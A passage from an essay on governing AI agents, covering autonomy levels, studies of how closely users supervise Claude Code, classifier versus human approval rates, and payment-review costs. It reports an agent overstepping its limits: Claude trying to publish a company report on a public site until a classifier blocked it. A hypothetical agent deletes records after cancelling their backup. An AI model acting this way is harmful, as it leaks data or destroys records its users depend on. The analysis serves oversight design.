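Liability is less useful when the loss is irreversible, and the law was written for humans. Cheong and colleagues object that an AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter it. They add that the model's trainer, the company hosting it, the application's developer and the user all shape what it does, which makes it unclear who the principal is. Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring and incentives will work well on agents that make decisions very quickly and in ways people cannot interpret. These are good reasons not to treat the software as a responsible employee, but a legislature can still make one of the people or companies involved pay.

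Desai and Riedl (2026), in the published version of *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, propose that engineers treat the law as a list of problems to solve. Agents usually buy things through an interface controlled by another company's software, which can refuse a request. If the bank's system declines any order above $1,000, a more expensive order for printers never goes through, and nobody has to argue about whether the seller believed the agent was authorized to place it. A spending limit like this can restrain an AI agent more reliably than a lawsuit restrains an employee, provided someone has set it correctly.

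### Grading agents by autonomy

Since nobody can list an agent's decisions, several researchers have proposed grading its independence as a whole. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
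| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent or switch it off, but cannot redirect it |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, has adopted these levels. The levels describe an agent's setup, not its capability. One product can therefore fall under several levels. Claude Code in auto mode is close to level 4, while the same model in manual mode has much less autonomy.

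Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue *autonomy certificates* stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer who added a tool would have to renew the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it attempt tasks alone, then give it more help each round until it succeeded often enough. This test could miss a dangerous kind of agent, because one that usually fails would not reach the top level, even if it never asked permission and acted without supervision.

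The levels are also a limited guide to danger. As Feng and colleagues note, an agent that can earn money on its own may pose similar risks to one that first needs a single click of approval. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades autonomy alongside three other dimensions: the complexity of an agent's goals, the generality of its abilities, and its *efficacy*, or how much it can change its surroundings. Efficacy runs from 0 to 5. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in any environment, while one with a small range of actions scores 1 in a simulation and 3 in the physical world, where nobody can simply reset the result.

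Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme for grading AI agents takes harm into account, so a regulator could leave a highly autonomous agent alone if it only plays simulated games. But the scheme has three environments: simulated, physical, and "mediated", in which an agent affects the world only through humans. An agent that transfers money directly does not fit any of them well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the scores heuristics and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, all of which matter for payments.

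In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed how autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They found that more autonomy brought some benefits, especially in the help an agent can give, but that full autonomy had no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. They would rule out fully autonomous agents but keep semi-autonomous ones, over which people retain some control.

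It is hard to tell which agents the ban would cover. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. On the table's wording, the ban would cover Claude Code, a popular product that routinely does this. On the fuller definition it probably would not, because Claude Code's sandbox and permission rules are constraints. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet.

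Feng and colleagues are more permissive. They accept that the risks of level 5 may usually outweigh the benefits, but argue that a user can make the result worse when the material is too complex to follow, and that a closed environment may contain the damage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained and its abilities are aligned and limited. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, emphasise what people lose when they cannot delegate, since agents could give ordinary users the help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers and brokers. They argue that someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. This is a good argument against blocking agents, but it supports delegation within limits, which Mitchell and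 colleagues also accept.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that humans should keep control, citing a 1980 false alarm in which American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing warning systems. This argument depends on people actually checking, and like the case for keeping AI out of launch decisions, it applies poorly to an agent that developers can test thousands of times in a sandbox.

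### How closely people supervise agents

Users of Claude Code give it more freedom as they get used to it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

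Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the interruptions do not show that users notice danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much.

The study also examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had connected to Claude. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent is probably too high. Human involvement was also less common in complex tasks (67 per cent) than in simple ones (87 per cent).

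Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97 per cent of the permission requests they saw, and that 62 per cent of users had at some point either skipped the checks or told the software to stop asking about commands. As with the bank clerk who approves loan refusals, the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

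The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests. They stopped only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

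The testers worked on projects that were not their own, and people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers leave it running. Still, the result is consistent with the experiments on human review of hiring and lending, and the difference is too large to dismiss easily. The result supports Anthropic's advice that governments should not require a person to approve every action. It gives much less support for removing people from rare, important decisions, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

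Users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. They probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste, but a person who reads one plan may have more real authority than one who clicks through the hundred steps that follow.

### Ten thousand payments

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent makes 10,000 payments averaging $800 and gets 20 of them (0.2 per cent) wrong. If the company loses the whole amount each time, the errors cost it $16,000. If an employee must approve every payment and catches 60 per cent of the errors, the loss falls to $6,400.

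The value of that approval depends heavily on the catch rate. The table also uses the rates from Anthropic's experiment, but that experiment involved dangerous computer commands, so its rates may not apply to invoices.

| Who reviews the payments | Share of errors caught | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $16,000 |
| An attentive employee | 60% | $6,400 |
| Someone as inattentive as the testers | 13.6% | $13,824 |
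| Software as good as the classifier | 89% | $1,760 |

If each approval takes a minute, the employee spends about 167 hours on the work. At a 60 per cent catch rate, the review saves $9,600, or about $58 an hour, which may just cover the employee's cost. At 13.6 per cent, it saves about $13 an hour, and the company would do better to accept the losses. If clerks made the payments themselves and got 0.3 per cent wrong, they would lose $24,000, so the agent would be an improvement even without supervision.

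A spending limit can greatly reduce the work of human review. Suppose 9,800 of the payments are for $400 and the other 200 are for $20,400, which gives the same average. If the error rate is the same for both, the 200 large payments account for slightly more than half of the expected loss. An employee who reviews only those, and still catches 60 per cent of the errors, saves about $4,900 on average with 2 per cent of the work. The employee may also catch more errors, since having fewer requests leaves more time for each and causes less fatigue.

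Here the company uses the size of the possible loss to decide when the agent needs a human. This works well for payments, because each one has a specific amount. It is harder to set a loss limit for an email to a customer or a change to a medical record.

### Permissions that combine

An agent can also cause serious harm without taking any step that needs approval. Suppose a small firm asks an agent to reduce its computing costs and permits it to cancel services that duplicate something the firm already has and to delete files that exist elsewhere.

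1. The firm keeps its customer records on its own server and pays an online service to hold a backup.
2. The agent cancels the backup service as a duplicate. This is permitted and looks reversible, because the originals are still on the server and the firm can subscribe again.
3. The agent then finds that the server is nearly full. Its list of files, made that morning, shows that the customer records also exist in the online backup.
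4. It deletes the records from the server. This too is permitted, because according to the list there is another copy.
5. The backup company erases the cancelled account, and the records are gone.

Either action alone would have been harmless. Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends on what else has happened, and a label given to a single action can soon become wrong. The finding that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible has the same problem, because Anthropic examined the actions one at a time and acknowledges that it could not reconstruct how they fitted into longer sequences.

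Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations which seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways that are difficult to prevent. Checking the combinations beforehand quickly becomes impractical. An agent's 20 permissions can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before counting the different orders in which it could use them.

Anthropic reports a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Reading the report was part of the job, and programmers routinely publish code on such sites, but together the two steps would have leaked company information. A classifier blocked the upload and prompted the user for a decision.

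The classifier could do this because it checks where information is going as well as which command the agent is using. It also treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and reviews everything a helper agent did when the helper finishes its part of a job. But if one agent cancels the backup in March and a different one deletes the files in April, neither agent's history contains both steps.

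The firm could instead prohibit a result by ruling that no agent may leave fewer than two copies of the customer records. Software could count the actual copies before every deletion or cancellation, whichever agent requested it. This outcome criterion applies before the harm occurs and would have stopped the agent at the cancellation. But the firm would need a separate rule for each result it wanted to prevent, and would have to think of that result before an agent produced it.
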